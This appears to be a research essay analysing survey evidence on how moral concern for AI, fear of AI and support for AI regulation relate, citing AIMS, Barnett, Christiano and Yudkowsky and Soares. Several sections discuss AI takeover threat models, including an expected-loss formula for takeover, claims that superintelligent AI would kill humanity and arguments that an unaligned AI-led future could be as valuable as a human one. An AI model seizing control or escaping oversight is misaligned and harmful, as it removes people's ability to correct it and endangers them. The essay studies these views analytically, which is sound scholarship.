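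### Is favouring humans a bias?

Barnett calls the preference for humans a bias. Whether it is one depends partly on an older dispute about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word speciesism, which *Science and Speciesism* traces to the 1970s. He used it to mean a bias toward the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them.

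The corresponding charge for AI is substratism, assigning lower moral worth to a mind because it is not made of biological material. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that there could be AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect. They think our duties to such AIs would not be appreciably weaker than our duties to humans, and that we would probably owe the AIs something extra for having created them.

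The principle of equal consideration applies only to comparable interests, and something that cannot feel or want anything has no interests to compare. If Ruth denies AI moral status because she thinks no machine can feel, she may be wrong about machines, but she is not speciesist in Singer's sense. She would be biased only if she still discounted the interests of an AI she believed could suffer as she does.

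Bernard Williams defended this kind of partiality in his essay "The Human Prejudice". According to teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he thought that partiality toward those who share our form of life needs no justification. He illustrated this with visitors from space who are superior to us but disgusting. He also asked what we should do if wise and benevolent visitors concluded that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who joined the visitors because their reasoning was sound would have missed something, and that other humans could fairly ask which side that person was on. The dispute between Barnett and his critics is nearly the same, with AIs in place of the visitors.

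An obvious objection is that people could defend loyalty to a race, sex or nation in the same way. Williams thought the cases differ. People openly give "it's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, while racists usually appeal to some supposed further difference, such as intelligence. But this depends on what people are willing to say aloud, and some racists have been open about their loyalties. Williams is more convincing when he doubts that every loyalty must first pass an impartial test. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) begins with Williams's complaint that philosophers too often tell people they have no right to ideas they hold. Few ethicists have followed Williams, though *Science and Speciesism* also lists Shelly Kagan among those who defend some version of speciesism.

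Partiality also comes in degrees. Williams defended favouring humans, but he thought we should care about nonhumans too. Favouring humans is easiest to defend when human survival is at stake and hardest when it would excuse cruelty for convenience. A survey that doesn't distinguish these attitudes will group people who agree with Williams with people he would have found callous.

### How do researchers measure partiality?

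The main tool for measuring partiality against animals is the Speciesism Scale, developed over five studies in *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018). People rate claims such as the claim that humans have the right to use animals however they want. Scores varied widely between people, stayed stable over four weeks, and predicted some real decisions. Speciesism also correlated positively with other forms of prejudice.

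Researchers at the Sentience Institute adapted the idea to AI. For the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues measured substratism as average agreement with two statements. They also asked whether AI should be subservient to humans, a question they took from a philosophical essay about robots as slaves. It wasn't part of the substratism index, but it is another possible sign of partiality. People could agree with any of these statements without being partial to humans:

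| Statement | Another reason to agree |
|---|---|
| "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." | Artificial beings cannot feel anything |
| "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to." | Artificial beings are property, like any other machine |
| "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." | An obedient AI is safer |

Someone who agreed with Williams might accept the first statement and reject the second. Averaging the two answers would place that person in the middle of the substratism index, along with people who have no firm view. The survey's definition of AI covers present and future systems, from simple programs to copies of human brains, so respondents may also have had different kinds of AI in mind.

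None of the three statements includes the assumption that the AI can suffer. Including it would be the clearest way to distinguish people who doubt that machines have feelings from people who would care less about a machine even if it had them. Without it, a high substratism score may reflect doubt like Ruth's as easily as bias.

### Substratism and moral concern

Substratism does predict moral consideration of AI. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed 283 responses. They measured substratism with six statements and examined it alongside age, politics, personality, attitudes to technology and many other factors. The four strongest predictors were substratism, identifying as a science fiction fan, techno-animism (roughly, the belief that technology can have a spirit) and positive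 emotions toward AI.

The researchers added these predictors in stages to show what each new group contributed beyond the earlier ones. They added preference for social hierarchy early and substratism later, at the same stage as two measures of threat. Substratism's link with moral consideration is therefore more than a by-product of preferring hierarchy or feeling threatened. However, they added emotions toward AI last, and their summary of effects gives each predictor's strength at the stage where it first entered, so the summary's figures for substratism don't account for how much people like AI.

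Part of the link also arises because the questions overlap. One outcome was whether people think the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings. Someone who has already agreed that artificial beings "always count for less than humans" has almost answered that question. The correlation shows that people answer consistently, but it explains little about why they deny AI moral status.

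*Substratism* (2026), by the three researchers who run AIMS and two colleagues, partly solves this problem. It reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. The researchers reduced a large pool of statements to an eight-item scale and found that a single dimension described the answers best. People with higher scores were more likely to put humans before AIs in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity. Scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. These choices overlap less with the wording of the scale than another opinion question would.

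The same studies suggest that substratism isn't simply partiality toward humans. People who score higher on substratism also put non-human animals before AIs, which a preference for our own species wouldn't explain. A preference for living things, or a dislike of machines, would explain it better. Substratism was also weakly correlated or uncorrelated with other prejudices and their underlying causes, whereas Caviola and colleagues found that speciesism correlates with other prejudices. If both came from a general tendency to favour one's own group, we would expect substratism to show similar correlations.

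### Do people who care about animals also care about AI?

If some people limit their moral concern to humans, we would expect them to show less concern than others for both animals and AI. In the 2021 AIMS data, Pauketat and colleagues did find that all their measures of moral consideration correlated positively, including those for sentient AI, animals and the environment. Vegans also expressed more moral consideration for AI than other people of similar background. On average, respondents gave animals and the environment more consideration than sentient AI, which is compatible with the correlations.

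Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern may spread from one kind of nonhuman to another. This would suit the partiality hypothesis, since people who have stopped favouring humans over animals would find it easier to stop favouring them over machines. But there are other reasons for the correlations:

- The questions had the same wording. Respondents rated whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment "deserve to be included in the moral circle", and a habit of agreeing would raise all three scores.
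- Some people may be more compassionate than others toward everything, humans included. They would care more about animals and AI without having rejected any preference for humans.
- The environment, unlike an animal, is not a creature with feelings of its own, so concern for it can hardly come from weighing comparable interests equally. Its place in the pattern points to something broader than Singer's argument.

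The finding about vegans is less open to the first objection, because a question about diet doesn't ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. But vegans are a small minority in the United States, so the estimate is probably based on few people. Vegans may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

In 2021, people tended to show more moral concern for kinds of AI they saw as more closely connected to humans. Exact digital copies of human brains were among the AIs that received more concern. Such copies would be made of the same material as any other program, so an objection to silicon cannot explain why they rank higher. Perhaps people extend some of their partiality toward humans to whatever resembles humans. They may also think a copy of a human brain is the kind of AI most likely to feel something.

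Partiality can explain the wider pattern only if the people who care most about animals also feel less threatened by AI and want less regulation of it. That seems far from obvious, because someone who distrusts large companies over factory farming may well distrust the companies that build AI.

### Substratism and fear

The best evidence that partiality predicts fear comes from *Substratism*, which reports that scores on the scale correlate with perceived threat from AI and with how much people interact with it. Presumably people with higher scores feel more threatened, as the hypothesis requires. But the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Before their study, Pauketat and Anthis expected feeling threatened to make people less willing to give AI moral consideration, which is the reverse of partiality causing fear.

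They based that expectation on research about how human groups view one another. Psychologists call a threat to a group's jobs, resources or safety a realistic threat, and a threat to its values or sense of being distinctive an identity threat. Earlier experiments had found that people see robots as a realistic threat when the robots outperform them or act more autonomously. If fear of this kind leads people to look down on AI, substratism would result from the fear it is supposed to explain.

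Partiality toward humans should show most clearly in identity threat. One statement Pauketat and Anthis used to measure it was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". Neither identity threat nor realistic threat was among their four strongest predictors of moral consideration. However, their identity threat scale had a reliability of only 0.50. Noise on that scale alone would shrink any correlation with moral consideration by nearly 30%, so a moderate link could easily have looked weak.

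Most Americans in 2021 thought AI should be subservient to humans, and people who felt more threatened were more likely to think so. This fits the hypothesis if wanting AI to serve us is a sign of partiality, but we would also expect anyone who is afraid of a dangerous machine to want it under control.

In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear relation between wanting AI to be subservient and either the risk cluster or the morality cluster. This counts against the partiality hypothesis. If partiality explained both clusters, and the question measured partiality well, people who wanted AI to be subservient should have feared it more and been less concerned for it.

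A single question is a noisy measure, and when most people agree with it, there is less variation to correlate with anything. Different people probably also agreed for opposite reasons. Enthusiasts who see AI as a useful servant may feel no threat, while frightened people want AI tightly controlled. Combining the two groups could leave no visible relation between agreement and fear. Pauketat and colleagues conclude instead that belief in human control and hierarchy may be a separate attitude with its own effects on views about safety and moral status.

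### Substratism and support for regulation

AIMS 2021 included both the substratism statements and the caution index, but even a strong relation between them would be hard to interpret, because two of the three bans in the index concern altered humans. Someone partial to humans may want humans to stay as they are without wanting the law to restrict AI companies.

The absence of a correlation between caution and moral consideration in 2021 gives an indirect clue. If partiality were the only thing connecting two attitudes, the correlation between them would be:

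correlation between the attitudes = (correlation of the first with partiality) × (correlation of the second with partiality)

Suppose partiality correlates with moral concern at −0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. Any correlation between concern and caution was probably no larger than about 0.06, because the survey could have detected one of that size. The correlation between partiality and caution would then be at most about 0.12, which is 0.06 divided by 0.5. It could be larger if something else, such as a habit of agreeing with statements, raised both concern and caution and hid partiality's effect. Still, on its face, the result suggests that partiality was at most weakly related to support for these bans.

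Pauketat and Anthis also found, by accident, that people who were more willing to act on behalf of AIs were apparently more willing to act to protect humans from them. They measured willingness to campaign for AI rights with six statements. Three were about campaigning against AI, including a willingness to sign a petition to protect people from harmful behaviour by AI. The researchers reversed the scores on these three, assuming that people who would campaign for AIs would refuse to campaign against them, but the reversed scores correlated negatively with the rest of the scale.

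Pauketat and Anthis dropped the three statements and suggested that respondents may have found the mixture confusing. Some people may also just be more willing than others to sign petitions. But the result is the opposite of what the partiality hypothesis predicts, and the petition is closer to ordinary AI regulation than a ban on robot-human hybrids is.

### How strong would partiality have to be?

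Under the formula above, for partiality alone to explain the 2023 pattern, it would need to correlate at about −0.45 with concern and 0.45 with fear, which would produce a correlation of −0.2 between the two. Correlations of −0.5 with concern and only 0.2 with fear would produce a correlation of just −0.1.

The link between partiality toward humans and moral concern may well be strong enough to support this explanation, though some of its strength comes from questions that nearly repeat one another. The link with fear is weaker evidence, because researchers have reported a correlation but have not shown that partiality causes the fear. Both findings also come from measures of substratism, which may reflect a dislike of machines or doubts about their feelings more than any attachment to humans. A useful test would ask people directly about pauses, safety standards and the other rules under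 public debate, and about how they would treat an AI that they believed could suffer.

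## Could the views be linked by reasoning from shared premises?

Ruth and Omar could have reached their views by argument, without favouring humans or rejecting that preference. Omar might think a future run by AIs would be nearly as good as one run by people, and conclude that there is less to lose. Ruth might think AI is dangerous and that dangerous things need laws. Arguments like these could make the three attitudes predict one another, but whether the correlations are positive or negative depends on people's premises.

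### How much would be lost if AIs replaced people?

Suppose AIs take control of the world. People alive at the time lose their lives or their freedom, and humanity loses the future it would otherwise have had. If the AIs build a civilisation of their own, and that civilisation has value, it makes up for part of the loss. A simple formula puts these together:

expected loss = p × [L + F × (1 − v)]

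- p is the chance of a takeover.
- L is the loss to people now alive.
- F is the value of a future led by humans.
- v is the value of a future led by AIs, as a fraction of F.

If p = 0.1, L = 1 and F = 100, the expected loss is 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 for someone who thinks an AI-led future would be worthless (v = 0), and 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 for someone who thinks it would be worth 90% as much as a human-led one (v = 0.9). Both put the chance of a takeover at 10%, but the first person's expected loss is about nine times as large.

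Moral status enters this formula through v, so it changes how bad a takeover would be but not how likely it is. Surveys could ask about badness and likelihood separately. If many people reasoned like Omar, those with more moral concern for AI would rate a takeover as less bad but no less likely.

Omar's reasoning can't explain much of the negative correlation between moral concern and perceived risk that Pauketat and colleagues found in 2023, because the AIMS statements about threat and extinction are mostly about likelihood. It might explain a little, because one statement is about the importance of AI safety, which depends on the stakes.

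The reasoning also works only if F is large. If F is 1, so that the whole human future counts for no more than the people now alive, raising v from 0 to 0.9 reduces the expected loss only from 0.2 to 0.11. Some forum users weigh the distant future very heavily, but probably few survey respondents do.

Barnett makes the argument in detail in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. He compares three moral outlooks, which correspond to different values in the formula. The numbers here are illustrative and not his:

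| What a person values | F | v | Expected loss if p = 0.1 and L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives, whether human or AI | 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The survival of the human species | 100 | 0 | 10.1 |
| The lives of people now alive | 0 | any | 0.1 |

Now suppose a long delay would cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9%, but would make people now alive lose half of what they stand to lose in a takeover (0.5 on the same scale). For the person who values the species, the delay prevents an expected loss of 1.01, which is more than 0.5, so that person should accept it. For the person who values all good lives it prevents only 0.11, and for the person who values those now alive only 0.01, so both should reject it.

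Barnett reaches the same conclusion. He thinks a significant delay is clearly beneficial only to someone who wants to preserve the human species as such. Such a person, he says, would accept postponing a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. He rejects this outlook as speciesist and sympathises with the other two outlooks.

The table also shows that someone can oppose delay without giving AIs any moral status. In the last row, v makes no difference because the person gives no weight to what happens after everyone now alive has died. So opposing a pause is poor evidence that a person cares about AI.

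### A morally important AI can still have bad goals

v measures more than moral status. In a 2018 post, the subject of the later essay *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between being a moral patient, for instance by being able to suffer, and having goals that we would be glad to see achieved. An AI could have either property without the other, and Christiano thinks the second matters more for the long-run future.

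Christiano compared AIs to companies. People who think of AIs as humanity's children imagine them spreading through the universe and making strange new art. He thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its profits. Even if that company had feelings we should respect, we might not want to give it control of the galaxies.

Two commenters on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed over much the same point. One argued that nothing guarantees that conscious beings will do good things, even for other conscious machines. The other replied that we have no such guarantee for any future, and that a future full of conscious, unaligned AIs could very plausibly be wonderful.

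Barnett also sides with the AIs in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He imagines a civilisation of AIs that take conscious satisfaction in making paperclips. He sees no more moral worth in a person's desire for a luxury watch than in this one, because he thinks the value in both cases lies in the satisfaction. He also doubts that AIs would want anything as odd as paperclips, because they will learn human concepts from human data.

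Christiano was less confident. When he made himself guess, he said that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the lost value, but that more thought could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. If v is 0.25, the expected loss in the example is 7.6, which is much closer to the figure for a worthless AI-led future than to Omar's.

Caring about AIs can even make a takeover look worse. If the AIs in charge created vast numbers of other AIs and let them suffer, someone who cared about those AIs might consider that future worse than an empty one. At v = −1, the expected loss rises to 20.1, twice the loss for someone who thinks AIs count for nothing. Long and Finlinson, who run Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI sentience and wellbeing, make a related point in *Are AIs People?* (2025). Finlinson notes that a takeover by a power-seeking AI is not necessarily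 good for other AIs.

Christiano worried that compassionate people would slide from "we should care about how AIs are treated" to "we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do". He thought this danger would grow as companies learned to build AIs that attract sympathy. If survey respondents make the same slide, those who are concerned for AIs will tend to be calmer about an AI takeover, even though the second view does not follow from the first.

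### Does belief in capable AI raise both concern and fear?

A person impressed by AI's capabilities might conclude both that it has a mind worth caring about and that it could overpower us. To do so, they must take capability as a sign of feeling as well as of danger. If people reasoned this way, moral concern for AI and fear of it would rise together, but the 2023 AIMS data show the opposite.

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that this confuses two separate properties, intelligence and consciousness. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and consciousness as having experiences that feel like something. An AI able and willing to eradicate humanity would need a great deal of intelligence, but it would not obviously need to be conscious. He imagines a method that makes an existing AI conscious without making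 it smarter. The result would be a conscious being about as clever as a cockroach or a mouse, which would give nobody a new reason to fear for humanity.

VanRullen suggests that people expect conscious AI soon mainly because they see how quickly AI is becoming more capable and assume that consciousness will keep pace. Even if he is right that this inference is confused, it can still produce a correlation between the views.

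People do, however, distinguish some of these properties when they answer surveys. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked how far large language models have 14 capacities. In their factor analysis, three factors fitted the answers well and a single factor fitted them badly. A loading shows how strongly a capacity goes with its factor, and is usually between 0 and 1:

| Factor | Capacities, with loadings |
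|---|---|
| Thinking and relating to people | Keeping goals that are safe for humans (0.87), being rational (0.85), being friendly (0.85), and six others |
| Self-direction | Seeking power (0.86), having its own motivations (0.85), deciding its own goals (0.74) |
| Feeling | Having feelings (0.67), experiencing emotions (0.64) |

The capacities that would make an AI frightening are in a different group from those that would make it a moral patient, so a person can think that a language model seeks power without thinking that it feels anything. The separation isn't complete, because feelings and emotions also load at about 0.25 on self-direction, and separate factors can still correlate.

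In another AIMS analysis, Pauketat and colleagues averaged all 14 capacities into one index of perceived mind and found that people who scored high on it perceived less risk. The loadings make this weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that belief in AI minds makes people afraid. Nine of the 14 capacities belong mainly to the first row of the table. They include upholding human values, having safe goals and being friendly. People who attribute those to AI have more or less said that it is safe, so we would expect them to fear it less.

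Only three of the 14 capacities concern self-direction, so the average could hide a positive relation between self-direction and fear. A fairer test would relate each factor separately to fear and to moral concern. If capability links the two attitudes, people who see more self-direction in AI should both fear it more and show more moral concern for it.

Ladak and colleagues offer some reason to doubt the second half of that prediction. Of the 14 AIs in their study, participants thought Cicero, a system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, was most able to plan and control itself, roughly level with a chicken. But they thought it most wrong to mistreat Jennie, a robot dog, which they also rated highest for feeling pleasure and pain. This comparison is between AIs rather than people, so people who see more agency in every AI may still care more about every AI.

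Even if intelligence and consciousness are separate, someone might have a reason for connecting consciousness with danger. VanRullen discusses several:

- A conscious AI might feel empathy for us and be less inclined to hurt us. He knows of at least two companies that aim to promote artificial consciousness partly for this reason.
- Some advanced abilities might be impossible without consciousness. Companies racing to build superhuman AI would then have to make it conscious, whether they meant to or not, and the most dangerous AIs would also be moral patients.
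- A conscious AI might turn on us because we had mistreated it.

Someone who accepts the empathy argument can care about conscious AIs and welcome them as safer. The other two possibilities give a person reason to both care about conscious AIs and fear them. VanRullen treats all three as exceptions to the general rule that intelligence matters for existential risk and consciousness doesn't. If people accept different exceptions, their reasoning could produce correlations that largely cancel out.

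### From danger to regulation

It takes much less reasoning to get from fear of AI to support for regulation. If AI could kill or impoverish people, that is a reason to limit it by law, and the argument requires no view about moral status. This reasoning alone could explain why, in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who perceived more risk favoured more regulation.

Even if AI is dangerous, a rule is worth having only if it reduces the danger by enough to outweigh the rule's drawbacks. Someone terrified of AI may think that a national pause would merely give the lead to a less careful country. Someone else may think human extinction very unlikely but want strict rules to prevent fraud or theft. One commenter on Barnett's thread thought AI was massively underregulated even leaving aside the problem of making it share human aims.

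If moral concern affects views on regulation only through fear, it should correlate less strongly with support for regulation than fear does. Suppose, for illustration, that concern correlates with fear at −0.2, and fear with support for regulation at 0.5. Concern would then correlate with support for regulation at −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. Each extra step in any chain of this kind weakens the correlation.

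Concern for AIs could also affect views on regulation directly, if people support a pause to spare AIs from suffering. This effect would offset any reassurance they get from thinking that AI lives have value.

### Caring about AI and fearing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the clearest examples of people who combine high concern for AIs with high fear of them. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that conscious AIs would deserve rights and good treatment. They reject the idea that only carbon-based life can matter. They also strongly expect that building superintelligent AI anytime soon would cause human extinction.

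They see no conflict between these views. They think a sentient AI would probably still have goals incompatible with ours, and would probably prefer to kill us if it became superintelligent. Humanity would have to stop it from getting that far, and its sentience would only add to the tragedy. They would also like companies to make their AIs less likely to be conscious, if possible, to avoid enslaving or mistreating new beings. They hope people will eventually build sentient machines as friends.

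Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barnett more about facts than about values. They think most superhuman AIs would probably not be conscious, because conscious feeling may be only one of many ways to perform the functions it serves in humans. Deep Blue beat the world's best chess players without feeling anything. Even an AI that started out somewhat conscious might discard its consciousness for something more efficient. They expect a takeover to leave a lifeless wasteland, so their v is close to zero, though they see a small chance that the AIs would build a magnificent civilisation.

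In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, by contrast, Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. He points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is probably not a rare accident. A person could switch sides in this dispute by changing their mind about consciousness, without becoming more or less partial to humans.

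Others worry about both AIs and people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that we should avoid both creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration. They think avoiding both will be extremely hard if we create AIs that merit such consideration. The two aims could conflict because keeping a dangerous AI under control might mean confining it or rewriting its goals, which would be hard to defend if it were a moral patient.

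Long and Finlinson are more hopeful. Long puts the chance that today's best AIs are moral patients at 5%, and the chance by 2030 at 40%. Eleos represents the interests of AIs, but Long also describes the stakes for safety as extremely high and wants to settle in advance when safety should take precedence. Both look for measures that serve AI welfare and safety. For example, learning what AIs want would help people treat them well and notice dangerous goals.

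A person can just as coherently doubt both that AI has moral status and that it is dangerous. Someone who regards AI as ordinary software may see no reason to be kind to it or to fear it, and might oppose a pause as pointless or support plain consumer protection. VanRullen comes close to this view of existing systems, though not of future ones. In 2025 he judged today's systems relatively low in both intelligence and consciousness. He doubted their consciousness because they learn words mainly from other words and not through seeing, touching and using things.

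People who worry about both and people who worry about neither raise the correlation between concern and fear, while people like Ruth and Omar lower it. If all four groups were the same size, the correlation would be zero, even if everyone had reasoned carefully. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.2 would still leave about 44% of people either above the median on both attitudes or below it on both.

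### Barnett's five premises

In his April 2024 post, Barnett listed five premises behind his optimism about AI and his doubts about heavy regulation. They bear on different parts of the question:

| Premise | His reasons | Effect on the case for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI is likely to overthrow governments by surprise | AIs can get what they want by seeking legal rights, working and trading | Lowers p |
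| Aligning AI will probably be fairly easy | GPT-4 behaves well, and people can judge an AI's actions more easily than produce them | Lowers p |
| Society will respond strongly to AI anyway | Societies tend to overregulate technologies | Makes extra regulation less useful |
| Unaligned AIs have moral value comparable to humans | They will probably be conscious and share many human concepts | Raises v |
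| People alive today deserve substantial weight | AI could speed up medicine and save many of them | Lowers F relative to L, and makes delay more costly |

A person could accept any of these premises and reject the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, agree that conscious AIs would matter but reject the first two premises. Someone else might share Barnett's trust in GPT-4 and still think societies regulate most technologies too little.

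One premise can also be false without the others being false. Barnett suggested that people could align an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter one, and continue from there. A commenter replied that, by this reasoning, a chain of models starting with the much weaker GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4, but that experiments had found this kind of chain didn't help in training chatbots. If the commenter is right, aligning AI may be harder than Barnett thinks, but that isn't evidence for or against AIs being conscious.

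Yet all five premises favour lighter regulation, which seems to need explaining if they are separate.

### Is so much agreement suspicious?

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) describes Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener mentions caring about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another, so we may suspect that Oliver decided to support the opera first and then looked for reasons.

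A similar suspicion applies to Barnett's list. Suppose five considerations are independent and each is as likely to favour lighter regulation as heavier. The chance that all five favour lighter regulation is 1 in 32, and the chance that all five favour the same side is 1 in 16. Agreement like Barnett's would then be unusual, though not astonishing. It is more likely that one of these assumptions is wrong.

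Three of the five considerations may share a premise. Barnett expects AIs to absorb human concepts from human data. That supports his view that they will matter morally, and it could also support his views that they will be easy to align and willing to live within human institutions. If this belief settled all three, their agreement would be the ordinary result of applying one idea consistently. The five considerations would then amount to three independent judgments, which would all agree 1 time in 4.

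Selection is also likely to have played a part. Barnett listed only the considerations that explain why he disagrees with other effective altruists, so they were bound to point mostly in one direction. Selection also affects who writes. If a thousand people settled the five questions by tossing coins, about 31 would find that every answer favoured lighter regulation, and they would have more reason than the rest to write a post against heavy regulation.

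A person who already dislikes regulation may also be biased, accepting weaker arguments against it and looking harder for faults in the arguments for it. Even a moderate bias has a large effect. If each of the five considerations had an 80% chance of supporting the side a person already favoured, all five would support it about one time in three.

We cannot tell from Barnett's list which of these explanations is correct. In a later post, Barnett mentions that he cofounded an AI startup, which gives him an interest in lighter regulation. But if he formed his views first, they may have led him to the startup. Lewis suggests checking which came first in such cases, and whether people who came to the question without such a commitment reach the same conclusion.

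Lewis also warns against dismissing Oliver's arguments just because we suspect he is biased, since a biased person can be right. We can reasonably give the arguments somewhat less weight, because Oliver may have left out opposing evidence, but that doesn't settle whether they are sound. Conclusions also sometimes agree without bias. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a forum post on a different dispute, argues that it would not be surprising if the best actions for people who give great weight to the distant future were also the best for people who don't.

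The same suspicion applies to Barnett's opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, would probably not be conscious, and would leave behind a world with nothing of value in it. These claims are also largely separate, and all of them support not developing such AI. Perhaps they are consistently applying one idea, that AI minds will be very unlike ours, just as Barnett may be applying the idea that AI minds will be much like ours.

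Lewis also suggests testing what happens when someone changes their mind about a premise. If Barnett became convinced that no AI could ever be conscious, his formal argument that an AI-led future might be as good as a human one would be much weaker. He might well still oppose a pause, because his concern for people now alive is also a reason to oppose one. That would not show that he was rationalising, since a person can have two good reasons for one view. But if people kept the same opinions on regulation whichever of their premises they gave up, those opinions probably would not depend on the premises.

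## Do general feelings about AI or group identities explain the pattern?

If people would keep their opinions about AI after giving up the arguments for them, those opinions may have a simpler source. Perhaps Omar likes AI and Ruth dislikes it, or each has adopted the views of a group they identify with. How much people like AI could explain why those with more moral concern for it fear it less, but it is a weak predictor of who wants regulation. Party identity fits the pattern even less well.

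### Judging AI by how it feels

People often judge a technology's risks and benefits by whether they like it, a habit that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may rate it as dangerous and useless, while someone who likes it may rate it as safe and useful, and neither may have considered how often reactors fail or how much electricity they produce. Ratings of risk and benefit then correlate negatively, even though actual risks and benefits often go together. A strong medicine, for instance, tends to have both larger benefits and worse side effects than a weak one.

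In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as improving our health or determining warfare. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value, from positive to negative.

| Correlation between | Across the 71 scenarios | Across the 1,100 people |
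|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.64 |
| Benefit and overall evaluation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Risk and overall evaluation | −0.80 | about −0.7 |

The figures in the middle column compare scenarios rather than people. The researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each scenario and found that scenarios rated riskier tended to be rated less useful. That could happen even if all 1,100 people agreed on every scenario, because AI that determines warfare may really be both riskier and less useful than AI that diagnoses disease. So the correlation of −0.52 doesn't show whether people who like AI see less risk in it.

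The right-hand column addresses that question by comparing people with one another, using each person's average ratings across scenarios. People who saw more benefit in AI saw much less risk, and both judgments correlated strongly with how positively they rated AI overall. We would expect this if a general like or dislike of AI shaped all the answers.

The questionnaire's layout might also have produced the pattern. The paper lists the scales as running from low-risk to high-risk, from useful to useless, and from positive to negative. If respondents saw them in that order, someone who habitually ticked toward the right would seem to find everything risky, useless and bad. But the likelihood scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen", so the same habit would also link higher expectations of AI to more negative ratings. Brauner and colleagues found no such link, which suggests the habit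 was not common enough to matter much.

However, a general like or dislike of AI does not fully explain the ratings. People who thought the scenarios more likely saw slightly more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and also slightly more benefit (0.14), whereas a general like or dislike would push risk and benefit in opposite directions. Some people probably expect AI to be more powerful than others do, and therefore expect more of both.

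### Does liking AI lead people to care about it?

Unlike Brauner and colleagues, AIMS measured moral concern for AI. In its 2023 supplement, positive emotions toward AI and trust in AI belonged to the morality cluster. Someone with warm feelings toward AI could agree that it deserves respect and disagree that it may be harmful without having any view on whether humans count for more than machines.

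Trusting a machine gives us no reason to think that anyone can wrong it, and people trust calculators and lifts without caring about their welfare. If people who trust AI are also more concerned about how others treat it, a general liking for AI may well explain both attitudes. Or they may think AI has a kind mind, and trust it and care about it for that reason.

Liking AI could produce a modest negative correlation between moral concern and fear even if it were only moderately related to each. If liking were their only shared cause, and correlated with moral concern at 0.5 and with fear at −0.4, concern and fear would correlate at −0.2. These numbers are illustrative, but −0.4 is weaker than the correlation of about −0.7 between risk and overall evaluation in the German survey.

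Feelings toward AI also seem to matter separately from partiality. In the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, positive emotions toward AI predicted moral consideration even after controlling for substratism and feelings of threat. The direction of causation is less clear, since someone who decides that AI systems deserve consideration may warm to them as a result.

A person can also like AI only as a tool. An accountant who enjoys using a chatbot might be dismayed to learn that it could suffer, because using it would then be a moral problem. The German respondents disliked the idea of conscious AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, they gave AI having "its own consciousness" an average risk rating of 51 and an overall value of −37. They gave AI that destroys humanity a risk rating of 42. Only about 230 people rated each scenario, so the gap between the two risk ratings could be due to chance, but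 it is remarkable that they were so close.

This dislike may help explain why moral concern and caution were unrelated in the 2021 AIMS data, since people who like today's AI do not necessarily like sentient AI. The 2023 supplement dropped the word "sentient" from most of the moral questions, so feelings about today's AI could affect the answers more directly. Nobody has tested this explanation.

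### Liking AI doesn't settle views on regulation

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that people who like AI want less regulation of it. We would expect them to if a general attitude to AI produced the whole pattern. The survey, run in April and May 2021, covered 3,524 US adults and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. Most of the students already worked in technology, but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

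The researchers asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it. They analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked equations in which researchers choose in advance which answers may influence which others. Software then estimates how strong each influence must be to reproduce the observed correlations. A good fit does not confirm those choices, because a model with some of the influences reversed may fit equally well.

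People who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support its use. But perceived benefit had little effect on support for careful management or government regulation.

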